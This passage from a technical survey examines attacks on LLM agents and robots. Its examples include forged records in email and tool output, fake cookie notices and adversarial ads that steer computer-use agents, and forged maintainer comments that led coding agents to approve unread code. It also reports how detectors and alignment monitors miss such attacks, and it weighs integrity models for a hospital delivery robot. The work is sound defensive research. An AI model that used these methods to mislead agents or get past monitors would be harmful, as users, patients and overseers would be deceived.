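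Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, assessed CaMeL from outside. They judged that it fully enforces two properties: every action traces back to the user's instructions, and data move only where their origin permits. They also judged that it does not protect a third property, judgment integrity. Let q be the user's request, d the untrusted data the agent must read, and J(q, d) the agent's decision. An attacker adds some content δ that does not change the correct answer. Judgment integrity requires that

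J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

where ⊕ means that the attacker has inserted δ into d. Their example is a paper that praises itself to influence an automated reviewer. The praise doesn't change the quality of the research, so it shouldn't change the review.

The definition works less well for the saline label. The label doesn't change what is in the bottle, so on one reading the robot should decide as if the label weren't there. But while a reviewer can judge a paper without the praise, a robot that ignores labels cannot tell one clear liquid from another. If "the correct answer" instead means the best answer from what the robot can see, the label does change it, and the requirement no longer applies.

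### Data disguised as trusted data

Choi and colleagues' data attacks exploit the way language models infer the structure of records. The attacker sends an email whose body imitates the format of the email tool's output, and the model mistakes part of the body for a separate, genuine record from a sender the attacker chose. Even an inexact imitation can work. Conventional software parses the format exactly and would treat all of it as one message body.

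Choi and colleagues tested this in AgentDojo, a simulated environment with email, banking, a shared drive, workplace chat and travel planning. They ran 108 data attacks and 935 attacks with planted instructions against agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Planted instructions succeeded in 0.2% of attempts with no added defence and in at most 0.7% with any defence. The data attacks succeeded much more often.

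| Defence | What it does | Data attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None added | Relies on the model's own training to ignore planted instructions | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Scans incoming text for planted instructions | 50.0% |
| LlamaFirewall AlignmentCheck | Asks a model whether the agent's actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Makes a plan first and gives the steps to separate executors | 40.7% |
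| Random codes | Adds unpredictable codes to the names of genuine fields | 28.7% |
| CaMeL, isolation only | Keeps untrusted material away from the planner | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | Adds tags and policies | 23.1% |
| Progent | Restricts tool calls and their arguments by rule | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks the influence of untrusted data on the program's decisions | 0% |

Llama Prompt Guard 2 caught 326 of the 935 planted instructions and none of the 108 data attacks, which contain nothing that looks like an instruction. AlignmentCheck flagged 14 of the data attacks but identified the injected data as the cause in only one. The agent was still doing what the user had asked, so its actions looked appropriate. A monitor on the hospital robot would have the same difficulty, because if bottle 3 contains saline, bringing it to room 214 is what the nurse requested.

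Isolation alone cut the success rate by about half. The remaining attacks made the reading model return a wrong value, which the program then used. Adding tags and policies barely helped, because CaMeL's code had a bug that dropped the tags when the reading model extracted a value. Choi and colleagues reported the bug to CaMeL's designers. Qu and colleagues had given CaMeL full marks for data flow, but they rated its design and did not test its code. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes more generally that data-flow guarantees hold only where the data is tracked, and that tracking rarely covers everything.

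Strict tracking stopped every attack, but the agent then completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without added defences. A robot's completion rate would probably drop even more, because the robot has to choose its bottle based on what it sees.

Random codes and Progent interfere much less with ordinary tasks, of which the agent still completed 83.3% and 81.4% respectively. The attacks that got past the random codes added a fake item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as a false transaction in a history that it was adding up. Choi and colleagues also tried stripping the characters that attackers use to imitate a record's format. In a separate test of six models on structured records, this cut the attack success rate from 31–43% to 3% or less. But the share of honest questions answered correctly fell from 81–85% to 68–72%, because genuine content uses the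 same characters. Covering all the text in a robot's photographs has a similar drawback.

Forged records that formed a complete, consistent structure succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time, depending on the model, while inconsistent ones succeeded only 11.8% to 20.0% of the time. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that false entries in a robot's world state worked far less often when they contradicted one another.

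### Why user confirmation failed

Many agents ask the user before doing anything consequential. Choi and colleagues found that this didn't protect the commercial agents they attacked. In one attack, the user asked a web agent to summarize product reviews, and a forged review led it to click a purchase button. Anthropic's Claude in Chrome did ask for permission to click on the site, but its dialog didn't identify the button or give a reason.

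They also attacked three coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In one attack, a developer asked the agent to apply a fix that the project's maintainer had recommended, but a stranger had posted a comment posing as the maintainer. Claude Code mistook the comment for the maintainer's, so its confirmation dialog described the command as the maintainer's suggestion. In another attack, a forged record led the agents to treat a code change as one they had already inspected. They approved the change without reading it, and the reasoning they showed the user made it look safe.

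Choi and colleagues infer from these dialogs that users would probably approve, though they did not measure how many would. A developer who checked the code independently could catch the attack, but would then be doing the work the agent was supposed to do.

The hospital robot might ask the nurse, "Deliver saline (bottle 3) to room 214?" She would say yes, because that is what she ordered. The question repeats the false entry, and she is not in the storeroom to see the bottle. Confirmation is more useful when the person knows something the robot doesn't. For example, a nurse standing in the supposedly closed corridor could see that it was open. The hospital case also has a close equivalent to the forged code inspection, which is a false record that a pharmacist has already checked the bottle.

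### Steering a plan along its own branches

CaMeL's plans are short when the tools have clear names and return structured results. In AgentDojo, the average plan has 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to computer-use agents, which look at a screen and operate the mouse and keyboard. The planner still cannot see the screen, so it must anticipate what might appear there. The average plan grew to 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, and roughly half of its steps were fallbacks that went unused in any given run.

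The planner organizes these steps into a loop of observing, verifying and acting. The program has the reading model describe the screen, then has a model judge whether the description fits a stated hypothesis, such as that a cookie notice is visible. The interpreter uses the answer to choose a branch the planner has already written, and the agent acts by clicking or typing. A robot that planned without seeing the corridor would work in the same way. It would photograph the corridor, have a model judge whether it is closed, and take the corresponding route.

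This protection reduced what the agents could do. Foerster and colleagues took 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without isolation and had it operate the screen under a plan written in advance. It completed 28.4% of them on the first attempt, and 56.9% in at least one of five attempts with different plans. Repeated attempts are harder to allow on a ward, where the robot cannot reset the storeroom after it drops a bottle.

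These branches also give an attacker more to exploit. Nearly every browsing plan includes a routine for dismissing cookie notices. Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. When the program asked for the location of the cookie notice, the reading model gave the location of the advertisement. The agent clicked it and landed on a site the attacker controlled. The attack contained no instruction, and the click was already in the plan. A delivery robot's check for closed corridors would be similarly easy to predict.

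Foerster and colleagues argue that more harmful outcomes are harder to achieve with false observations. A single false observation can redirect an agent or stop it from finishing its task. To steal money, however, the attacker needs a user who has asked for a payment, and must falsify at least two observations consistently, such as the locations of the recipient field and the confirm button. In the hospital errand, though, one false label is enough to cause a harmful outcome.

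They then tested two checks that use a second model to review the reading model's answer. The page-structure check gives another model the page's underlying code and asks whether the proposed click is consistent with it. The agreement check also gives the screenshot and the first answer to an independent model, usually from a different company. If either check flags a possible attack, the agent stops.

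| Check | Fake cookie notices flagged | False alarms on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Page structure against screenshot | 6 of 10 | 4 of 17 |
| Agreement between models | 5 of 10 | 3 of 17 |

Ten runs per check give only a rough idea of the detection rates. The two checks also faced different versions of the attack, so the figures don't show which is better. Each check raised false alarms on three of the eight browser tasks, so an agent using either one would often stop unnecessarily. Most of the false alarms came from genuine cookie notices that the checks flagged as fake.

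The page-structure check did best against simple advertisements, for which the advertiser supplies only a picture and a link. The site's own code marks the space as an advertisement, and the attacker cannot remove the mark. Other advertisements let the advertiser write its own code, so the attacker could replace the mark with one for a cookie notice. The page's structure then matched the false picture.

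A second attack got past both checks, even when the researchers made them strict enough to raise many false alarms. The researchers altered the pixels of an advertisement until the reading model, asked to find a database of natural products, chose a link to a particular drug and gave a plausible reason. The advertisement looked like random noise, and neither the page nor the answer contained an obvious sign of an attack for the checks to detect. The researchers had full access to the reading model, the open model UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which made the attack easier to build.

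The agreement check relies on the observation that images designed to fool one model seldom fool another, so it may help when a model misreads something. But two vision models from different companies would both correctly read the false saline label as "saline". Their agreement would not corroborate the label, because the attacker has to falsify only that label to convince both. The page-structure check came closer to corroboration with simple advertisements, because the attacker controlled the picture but not the site's own marks.

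### Limits fixed before the agent looks

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) presents COBRA, a defence designed against branch steering. COBRA keeps CaMeL's two-model split and restricts what each branch may do. Before the agent sees any untrusted content, the planner writes its program from the user's request and from descriptions of websites and tools that the user has approved, then attaches to each branch the sites, operations and values allowed there.

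When the program runs, the reading model must return each observation in a declared form, such as a price or a date, or report that the information isn't visible. Ordinary software chooses the branch and checks every outgoing web request and tool call against the current limits. If the plan allows a request with a price of $40, for example, the software blocks one with a price of $80. An outer branch's limits still apply inside an inner branch, and permissions end when the agent leaves the branch that granted them. If a task depends on a sensitive value that neither the user nor an approved source has supplied, COBRA asks the user for it before starting.

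The researchers built STEER-Bench to test COBRA. It has 101 tasks, including bank transfers, warehouse logistics and clinical dose changes, and 199 attack runs, 74 of which can also be used against agents without COBRA's features. On those 74, attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against plain two-model isolation. COBRA stopped all 199 attacks. When the researchers switched off whichever COBRA component an attack targeted, the attacks' average success rate rose to 87.6%. On tasks without attacks, COBRA retained 97% of the isolated agent's performance and blocked legitimate actions in four of 138 runs.

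Zingrillo and colleagues counted an attack as successful only when the harmful action broke the limits in force at that moment, so zero successes does not rule out harm caused by false values within the limits. The result shows that software can enforce the limits reliably, but it gives little information about how much harm an attacker can do without breaking them. The attacker in their tests knew how COBRA worked but could not see the plan or adapt to it.

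The team that built COBRA also built STEER-Bench, so results on other researchers' benchmarks are useful. On four such benchmarks, COBRA blocked all 1,259 attacks within its scope. On one of them, WASP, the result depended on how detailed the limits were. When COBRA had only a list of permitted websites, it blocked the five attacks that tried to reach another site, but all 14 that misused a permitted site succeeded. With an approved description of each site's operations, it blocked all 19. Two more attacks depended on the meaning of free text inside an otherwise permitted request, which COBRA cannot check.

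On a broader set of 361 computer tasks, strong models completed fewer tasks under the restrictions. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% as an ordinary agent and 38.8% when it filled both roles in COBRA. Kimi K2.5 completed 42.1% and 25.5%, respectively. A small model did better under COBRA because GPT-5 did its planning. In each case the agent had up to five attempts.

### A false value inside the limits

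COBRA limits what a false value can cause, but does not establish whether the value is true. The plan allows a set of values for a detail in a given branch, and the check accepts any value in that set, including a false one supplied by an attacker. The check excludes every false value only if the set contains nothing but the true value, which means that whoever set the limits already knew it.

For the hospital robot, C might be a list of approved patient rooms, stored as positions on a map. If someone hangs a plate reading "214" on the loading dock, the check stops the robot because the dock's position isn't on the list. If someone swaps the plates on rooms 214 and 241, the robot goes to room 241, which is on the list, and delivers the saline to the wrong patient. A safer check would allow only the mapped position of room 214 on this errand. The swapped plates would then do no harm if the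 map is right and the robot knows where it is. This works because the hospital already knows where the room is, so the robot doesn't need to read the plate.

The other false facts leave less room for tightening.

| False fact | Limit set before the errand | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A plate reading "214" on the loading dock | Positions of approved patient rooms | The check stops the robot |
| Swapped plates on rooms 214 and 241 | Positions of approved patient rooms | The robot delivers to room 241 |
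| Swapped plates on rooms 214 and 241 | Position of room 214 only | The check stops a delivery to room 241 |
| A saline label on disinfectant | Only bottles that the world state lists as saline | The robot delivers disinfectant |
| A fake "corridor closed" sign | Only approved detours, waiting or returning | The robot is late, but stays on approved routes |

The robot has to accept both "open" and "closed" as possible answers about the corridor, or it could not respond to real closures. Designers can still make each branch less dangerous, for instance by keeping detours away from places where someone might tamper with the load. They could also use the pharmacy's stock records to allow only the bottle in a particular slot. That would defeat a false label on a bottle elsewhere in the storeroom, but it would not help if someone had put disinfectant in that slot.

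Restricting a value to a short list limits how many outcomes an attacker can choose between, but not how harmful the worst one is. A list of 40 rooms gives the attacker at most log₂ 40, or about 5.3, bits of influence over the destination. The question of whether bottle 3 contains saline has only two possible answers, but a false "yes" puts disinfectant at the bedside. Some designers have reasoned that values from a short list can do only limited damage. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes an optional exception in FIDES, the other shielded planner mentioned earlier, that lets values such as yes or no pass a policy because their influence is bounded. The exception is off in FIDES's own evaluation.

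### Where a robot could check its actions

COBRA inspects web requests because a mouse click doesn't show what it will do. The same click might open a tab or confirm a bank transfer, depending on what is under the pointer. The request that follows has named fields, such as an amount and a destination, which software can check against set limits. A robot's motor commands are like clicks, since a sequence of joint angles doesn't show whether the arm is setting down saline or disinfectant.

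The robot's closest equivalent to a web request is the skill call, a command from the planner to the executor such as "place bottle 3 in room 214". A checker could restrict which skills, objects and rooms each branch may use, much as COBRA restricts requests. But while the account named in a payment request determines where the money goes, listing bottle 3 as saline in the world state only records the robot's belief and doesn't change what the bottle contains.

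Zingrillo and colleagues run into this problem on the web. Some shops' checkout requests list the items but not the total price, so COBRA has to read the price off the screen. It may be unable to tell the shop's figure from one in an advertisement or a customer's review, so it cannot reliably enforce a spending limit. A robot that handles labeled goods would normally face this problem.

A checker closer to the motors would depend less on names. It could compare the robot's measured position with a map and stop the robot from leaving the permitted area, or it could limit speed and force. The position check would keep the robot away from the loading dock even if every sign in the building were false, as long as the robot's estimate of its position was accurate. But the checker could not detect a false label on a bottle, because it would have no information about the contents.

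Hospitals could also put checks outside the robot, in equipment they control over a network. For example, electronic door locks could open to the robot only for the room on its current errand. Swapping the number plates would not change which door unlocks, so a misled robot could not enter the wrong room. Similarly, a dispensing cabinet could release only the ordered item, so the robot would not need to read labels. These devices resemble COBRA's checkpoints most closely, because they sit between the agent and the things it affects and do not rely on its perception. However, they protect only what the hospital has put behind a lock, and the cabinet could still release the wrong item if someone filled it incorrectly.

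No checkpoint that reads only the command can catch every false fact. Zingrillo and colleagues also tested COBRA on MCPTox, a benchmark that includes 13 attacks in which the harmful call to an outside tool is identical to the legitimate one, but the server secretly does something different with it. COBRA could not distinguish the harmful calls from the legitimate ones. Likewise, the command to place bottle 3 at the bedside in room 214 is the same whether the bottle holds saline or disinfectant, so a check would have to examine the bottle to catch the error.

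## Can any architecture tell trusted from untrusted facts about the physical world?

To prevent the disinfectant case, a design would have to rate the trustworthiness of both a command and the facts about the scene behind it. Computer scientists have rated stored information this way since the 1970s, and they call the property integrity. Kenneth Biba's model traces where information came from. David Clark and David Wilson's model also requires information to match the world outside the computer.

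### Biba's rule applied to a camera

Biba wrote his model in 1977 for military computers. It assigns an integrity level to every object, such as a file, and to every subject, meaning a running program that reads and changes objects. A high level marks information whose sabotage would do serious damage, and which only trustworthy parties may therefore change. In the strict version of the model, a program may read only objects at its own level or above, and may change only objects at its own level or below. With il(x) for the integrity level of x, a subject s and an object o:

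s may read o only if il(s) ≤ il(o)

s may change o only if il(o) ≤ il(s)

If information passes from object o₁ through a program s into object o₂, the two rules give il(o₂) ≤ il(s) ≤ il(o₁). The same reasoning covers a chain of any length, so low-integrity information can never reach a high-integrity object.

A robot's command to place a liquid at a bedside needs a high integrity level, because a wrong command can injure a patient. The photograph of the storeroom shelf has a low level even if the camera works perfectly, because anyone who has been in the storeroom could have changed what is on the shelf. Li, Mao and Zdancewic, in *Information Integrity Policies*, describe an integrity label that lists everyone who may have modified a piece of data. For the shelf, that list would include the pharmacy, the cleaners and any visitor who got in. The perception model uses the photograph to update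 the world state, which the planner uses to choose the command. By the inequality above, the command can have no higher level than the photograph, so the strict rule forbids it.

Li and colleagues state the same demand as a property of a whole program, called noninterference. A program f takes an untrusted input a and a trusted input b, and produces an untrusted output c and a trusted output d. It is noninterfering if, for every a and a′,

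f(a, b) = (c, d) implies f(a′, b) = (c′, d)

If a is the camera image, b the nurse's request and d the robot's motion, then the robot must move in exactly the same way whatever the camera shows, so it could not steer around a person. Only something like the fenced industrial arm, whose engineers fix every position in advance, could meet this requirement.

Biba also proposed less strict policies. Under his low-water-mark policy, a program may read anything, but its own level drops to that of the lowest object it has read. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) applies this policy to agents built on language models. Reading untrusted data lowers the agent's level, and a lowered agent may not authorize a consequential action. A delivery robot would lose its authority to deliver as soon as it looked down the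 corridor, and in Biba's scheme a program can recover its level only by restarting. Under his ring policy, levels stay fixed and a program may read anything. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, this policy assumes that the program handles poor inputs correctly. Most robots with language-model planners in effect follow the ring policy, but the planners that Liu and colleagues tested did not meet its assumption, because they adopted most of the false entries they received.

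### Books that have to match the storeroom

Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, based their 1987 model on commercial bookkeeping. Only certified programs may change important data, and each must take the data from one valid state to another. Information from outside, such as a form typed in by a clerk, is not trusted until a certified program has checked and converted it.

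One group at the workshop worried that "valid" could come to mean only "internally consistent". A user could then corrupt the accounts in any way that left them balanced. A robot's world state has the same weakness, because an entry that lists disinfectant as saline is consistent with a stock list that expects saline on that shelf.

Clark and Wilson therefore wanted periodic checks that the data matches the world as well as being internally consistent. The workshop's example is a storeroom, where someone balances the inventory records and then counts what is in the bins. The model also relies on separation of duty, in which different people perform different parts of a transaction so that no single person can make the records consistent but false.

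Wilson's group at the workshop considered separation stronger when two people reach the same result by independent methods than when they do exactly the same thing, as when two typists key in the same form. Two nurses who both read the label on bottle 3 provide the weaker kind, as do two vision models from different companies. A nurse who reads the label and a pharmacist who tests the liquid provide the stronger kind. Li and colleagues also require that neither party can influence the other.

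Another group pointed out that verified data becomes less certain with time. It proposed stamping each item with the time of its last check and reporting any check that staff had missed. If a pharmacist examined bottle 3 at eight in the morning and the storeroom was open at noon, the morning check establishes little about the bottle's contents in the afternoon.

All of this requires people who have time to go and look, and a hospital buys a delivery robot partly so that staff don't have to make the trip. Clark and Wilson found it hard to fit activities outside the computer, such as verifying an inventory, into a formal model. Their software can require a check, but someone still has to do it in the storeroom.

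### What it takes to upgrade a fact

A useful robot has to act on some of what it sees, so its designers need a controlled exception to Biba's rule. Security researchers call this exception endorsement, which Askarov and Myers (2011) describe as the intentional use of untrusted information to affect trusted information or decisions. They consider strict noninterference too rigid for most real programs. In Narisetty and colleagues' version of Biba's model, integrity can be raised only through endorsement from a trusted channel.

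In program code, endorsement can require very little checking. Li and colleagues give an example in which a function accepts a number from anyone, replaces it with zero if it is negative, and returns the result as fully trusted by its owner, Alice. The function ensures only that the number isn't negative, yet the program may then use it wherever Alice's own data may go. Automatic checking of the code can confirm that the program had Alice's authority to make the upgrade, but it can't detect that the upgrade was a mistake. A hospital would make this kind of mistake if it authorized its robot to endorse any bottle with a readable label, and the robot would be acting within its authority each time it endorsed one.

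An endorsement rule therefore has to specify which fact it upgrades, for what use, for how long and after what check. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for software agents with long-term memory, sets these terms for digital data. An untrusted value may reach a sensitive action only after the user has confirmed that value for that tool, and the approval lasts as long as the agent retains its local copy. This works tolerably for an account number. But if a nurse approved the entry "bottle 3 contains saline" on Monday and someone then refilled the bottle, the approval would still stand on Tuesday because the text of the entry would not have changed. *PerMIT* also notes that what an agent displays can influence what the user types next, which the system then accepts as trusted input.

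Some endorsements don't need a user. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus*, an isolated model sorts an incoming email into one of a few fixed categories, and the program endorses the category for use as the subject line of a reply. An attacker can make the model choose the wrong category but can't insert their own text. A wrong subject line does little harm, unlike a wrong answer about saline.

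The person or component that performs the check must also be hard to corrupt. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a system that gives each tool call the lowest trust level among all the data it depends on, much as in the Biba model. The paper leaves open how to upgrade trust, but says that any component with this power must sit outside the language model and resist manipulation. It suggests tying each upgrade to a specific value and keeping an auditable record. These precautions protect the upgrade procedure but give the component no evidence about what is in the bottle.

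### Two storerooms with the same readings

Suppose a robot could face either of two scenes. In the honest scene, bottle 3 contains saline. In the tampered scene, someone has emptied the same bottle and refilled it with a clear disinfectant. Every channel the robot can consult, including cameras, scales, databases and messages from staff, gives the same readings in both scenes. The robot chooses its actions from those readings, so it behaves identically in both. If no action is acceptable in both scenes, the robot must do something unacceptable in at least one of them.

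Choosing at random doesn't help. If the robot picks an action from A_h with probability p, it can pick one from A_t with probability at most 1 − p, so its error rates in the two scenes add up to at least 1. When the only options are to deliver the bottle or to withhold it, the errors are false rejection in the honest scene and false acceptance in the tampered one:

P(false rejection) + P(false acceptance) = 1

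Real readings usually differ a little between the two scenes. Let δ be the largest difference that the change of scene makes to the probability of any set of readings, so that δ is 0 when the readings are identical and 1 when they always give the tampering away. Statisticians use the same quantity to bound the errors of any test that must decide between two hypotheses. Here it gives

P(false rejection) + P(false acceptance) ≥ 1 − δ

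A better planner can bring the robot closer to this floor but never below it. To lower the floor, the robot needs readings that differ more between the two scenes.

The robot might get such readings by acting, for instance by lifting the bottle to feel its weight or shaking it to see whether it foams. The argument still holds, provided r covers everything the robot could find out before the harm is done. The scenes will diverge after the robot puts the bottle at the bedside, but by then the evidence will be what happens to the patient. A human porter with the same readings and choices would face the same limit, so it does not depend on the robot's running a language model.

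The argument has three premises, and a designer can escape it by defeating any one of them.

The robot can tell the scenes apart if some channel responds differently to saline and disinfectant and the attacker cannot alter that channel. A visitor would find it hard to falsify the counters that measure how far the robot's wheels have turned, but the counters read the same whichever bottle is on board. The label would distinguish the bottles if nobody had tampered with it. The pharmacy's database may be out of the attacker's reach, but it records only what the pharmacy put on the shelf last week, which may not be what is there now.

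Some action may be acceptable in both scenes. For example, the robot could take the bottle to a pharmacist for testing instead of to the bedside, without needing to know which scene it was in. But if the patient needs fluid within ten minutes, the detour is unacceptable in the honest scene, and A_h and A_t no longer overlap. A robot that takes a detour whenever it is in doubt would also help an attacker who wants to delay the infusion.

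The tampered scene may be impossible to create. If only pharmacists can open the cabinet, a visitor can't create scene t without breaking the lock or recruiting a pharmacist. Engineers similarly assume a limit on how many of a robot's sensors an attacker can corrupt, then calculate how many uncorrupted ones they need. Such assumptions can be reasonable, but they describe locks, staff and visitors, so nobody can verify them by inspecting the robot's software.

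### Counterfeit signs and refilled bottles

Many proposals for trustworthy data rely on provenance, which is good at exposing forged sources, such as a "corridor closed" sign that a visitor printed with the hospital's logo to look as if it came from the facilities department. Provenance doesn't expose the false label on a refilled bottle, because the label really did come from the manufacturer and is unaltered. The label was true when the bottle left the factory and became false when someone refilled the bottle with something else.

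A digital signature can verify the source of a label but not the contents of the bottle. The manufacturer uses a secret key to compute a code from the label's text and prints the code beside it. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that text. Bhattarai and Vu want every input to an agent to carry an unforgeable tag of its origin. A hospital that signed its closure notices this way could program its robots to ignore the home-printed sign. The same robots would accept the refilled bottle, because the signature on its label is still valid.

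Li and colleagues mention a correct digital signature as a reason to endorse data from a network. It is a good reason for network data because the program uses the same bits that the signature covers. In the storeroom, the signature covers the label, but the patient receives the liquid, which is connected to the label only by the glue that holds the label on the container and the cap that keeps the container closed.

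| Tampering | Source of the text | Signature check | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A home-printed "corridor closed" sign | Forged | Fails | The signature check |
| A home-printed saline label on disinfectant | Forged | Fails | The signature check |
| A genuine saline label moved to a bottle of disinfectant | Genuine | Passes | A test of the liquid |
| Disinfectant in a genuine saline bottle | Genuine | Passes | A broken seal or a test of the liquid |
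| Genuine door plates swapped between rooms 214 and 241 | Genuine | Passes | The robot's position on a map |
| A genuine closure notice still up after the corridor has reopened | Genuine | Passes | An expiry date in the signed text |

The designer can also sign more than the name. A signed door plate could include its coordinates, so that a robot with an independent estimate of its position would notice if plates had been swapped. A signed closure notice could include an expiry date, and a manufacturer could add a seal that tears when someone opens the bottle. These measures work because they add a reading that differs between the original scene and the tampered one. The door plate's signature makes the coordinates trustworthy, but the robot needs its own position estimate to detect that the plate is on the wrong door.

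Provenance labels also depend on whoever assigns them, a step that Narisetty and colleagues call under-specified. Most schemes treat whatever the user types as trusted, so the labels are wrong from the start if someone tricks the user into pasting in outside text. They also report that in the deployed form of FIDES, the shielded planner with data tags, data defaults to trusted if someone forgets to label it. In the hospital, a nurse might see the false label and tell the robot to fetch the bottle with the blue cap. The robot would then have a false fact from its most trusted source.

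### Facts that no sensor reads

The philosopher John Searle separated facts that hold whatever anyone thinks from institutional facts, which exist only because people accept certain rules. A banknote is paper or plastic regardless of what anyone believes, but it is money because people count it as money. A robot's world state contains both physical facts, such as the weight of a bottle, the temperature of a refrigerator and the presence of a trolley in the corridor, and institutional facts, such as who owns the bottle, which patient is assigned to room 214 and whether the robot is allowed to enter a ward.

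No camera or scale can detect an institutional fact directly. Two corridors may be physically identical even though the facilities department has closed one of them by order. In the notation above, δ is 0 for every physical sensor, however many the hospital adds. A sensor can only pick up signs of the fact, such as a notice, which people can forge. The robot has to consult a record or a person with authority.

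For the same reason, checking provenance helps more with institutional facts than with physical ones. A manufacturer's label only reports what a liquid is, so it can be genuine and still wrong. But if the facilities department has the power to close a corridor, its order is what makes the corridor closed. Once a robot has confirmed that the order is genuine, that the signer had the authority and that nobody has withdrawn it, there is almost nothing left to check.

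Many everyday entries in a robot's world state mix institutional and physical facts. "Corridor closed" may mean that the department has ordered the corridor closed or that a trolley is blocking the way. A signed notice can confirm the order and a distance sensor can confirm the obstruction, but neither can confirm both, so a single entry for "closed" makes it hard to apply the right check. In the saline errand, the contents of the bottle are a physical fact and the doctor's order that this patient should receive it is an institutional one, and a robot could get either one right and the other wrong.

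Institutions also misrecord their own decisions. A clerk who types 241 for 214 creates a record that has a genuine source but doesn't match what the hospital decided. The remedy is to ask someone else who would know. The NIST report mentions that a bank's auditors write to customers to confirm their account balances, but adds that these letters are outside the system's control, so the bank's software can give little assurance that the check happens. Clark and Wilson thought their model worked best where data can be compared with an external reality, and gave election forecasts as a case where none exists until the votes are in. An institutional fact can be compared with other people's records and memories, but these may share an origin. A ward list and a wristband printed from the same admissions record would repeat the clerk's mistake, though a nurse who asks the patient's name might catch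 it.

### Boundaries, trust levels or judgement

Agent security researchers disagree about where to focus, and their proposals vary in how well they work when a system must judge whether a claim is true instead of whether an instruction is authorized.

Bhattarai and Vu favor deterministic boundaries and state the guarantee of their Trinity checker as a theorem. If the checker is correctly built and covers every action, no sequence of model outputs can bring about an action that the checker's authorization function, σ, denies. This holds however badly the planner has been misled. But σ decides from a context of identities, labels and similar information, so it can protect against a false scene fact only if the true one reaches that context through a source the attacker can't alter. If the context takes its entry for bottle 3 from the camera and that entry is false, σ can allow the robot to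 deliver disinfectant without violating the theorem.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says such guarantees depend on the policy, the correct operation of the trusted computing base (the parts of a system that enforcement relies on) and a check on every relevant action. Tools and their outputs normally fall outside that base, except for any component that enforcement needs. If a robot's checker used a scale, the trusted parts would therefore have to include the scale, its wiring and its calibration, all in a building open to visitors. The paper also notes that an enforced policy may not capture what people intended.

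There is still little evidence on how well deterministic checkers withstand a determined attacker. Narisetty and colleagues tested one, Progent, with a small open-weight model. Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with knowledge of the defence did no better, at 2.6%. The researchers call this a single data point, from a weak model and one hand-written attack template. The test also used planted instructions, not false facts.

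Choi and colleagues argue for dividing data into finer trust levels, and would bar a model from basing sensitive decisions on untrusted data without validation. A camera's view of a shelf comes without such levels, but the robot's software could add them. Its world state could store "Camera 1 read the word 'saline' on object 3 at 10:02" as a record of what the robot's own equipment did, and "Object 3 contains saline" as a conclusion that depends on trusting whoever wrote the label. A checker could then require more evidence before a bedside delivery, while accepting the label alone for restocking a shelf.

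The separation would also help keep text on a label from passing as one of the robot's own records. Such text might imitate the records' format, as the emails in Choi and colleagues' attacks did, and so falsify an entry that a visitor could not otherwise reach, such as a completed pharmacist's check. No one appears to have tested this attack on a robot. If it works, ordinary software would have to keep the levels apart, because punctuation in the planner's prompt would not be enough.

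Their model assumes, however, that tools and outside services are honest and work as intended. A camera can meet that assumption and still photograph a false label. *Causality Laundering* adds the practical limit that trust labels on individual fields are only as good as the care with which someone assigned them. If every field simply inherits the level of its record, the finer scheme is no more precise than the coarse one. Even with careful labeling, the word on the bottle remains untrusted, and the errand still depends on it. Finer levels show a checker where the doubt is, but they don't remove it.

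The remaining proposal is to have a model judge how reliable each fact is, using either the planner itself or a separate model that weighs reports from several agents. A trained model can detect a liquid with the wrong tint, a bottle in the wrong section or a hospital sign in an unfamiliar typeface without a written rule for each. Unlike a rule designed for the worst case, it can also take into account that most labels are accurate.

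But an attacker can manipulate the same cues. Bhattarai and Vu's argument against separating commands from data by content alone also applies to judging truth by appearance. Detectors of planted instructions have a discouraging record too. Narisetty and colleagues report that Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time by adapting their attacks to each. Repeated attempts also help the attacker. In one set of coding tests on Claude Opus 4.5, a model that Anthropic has since replaced, the attack success rate rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

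Someone swapping labels in a storeroom probably gets far fewer than a hundred attempts, and each one risks discovery. Learned judgement may therefore resist physical tampering better than these figures suggest, though nobody has measured this. Learned judgement still can't provide a guarantee. It can help a robot use all of the δ in its readings and choose sensibly between the two kinds of error, but it can't increase δ.

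Robot designers can use all three if each has a different role. A deterministic checker should decide which actions need support and refuse those without it. Trust levels should record that support and carry it from the sensors to the checker. A learned judge should be able to lower the trust in a fact or ask for another look, but never to raise it. An attacker who gets a false fact past the judge then gains nothing beyond what the other checks already allow. The attacker can still trigger needless distrust, which wastes time and may itself be harmful on a ward.

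### What a guarantee can say

Suppose a hospital keeps its saline in a locked dispensing cabinet that reports each release to the robot's checker. The hospital could then guarantee that the robot will place a liquid at a bedside only if the cabinet released that bottle for this errand and the bottle has stayed in the robot's locked compartment since. The software can establish each of these conditions, but the guarantee doesn't cover what the bottle contains. To conclude that the patient receives saline, the hospital must also assume that the pharmacist filled the cabinet correctly, that both locks held and that the supplier shipped the right product.

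The general form is as follows. Let F be the scene fact that makes a sensitive action acceptable, and let C be the set of channels that the checker consults. The robot will never take the action while F is false, provided that:

- the checker examines every such action, and the checker and the channels in C work as intended;
- every scene that an attacker could create in which F is false produces readings on C that the checker rejects;
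- F does not change between the check and the action.

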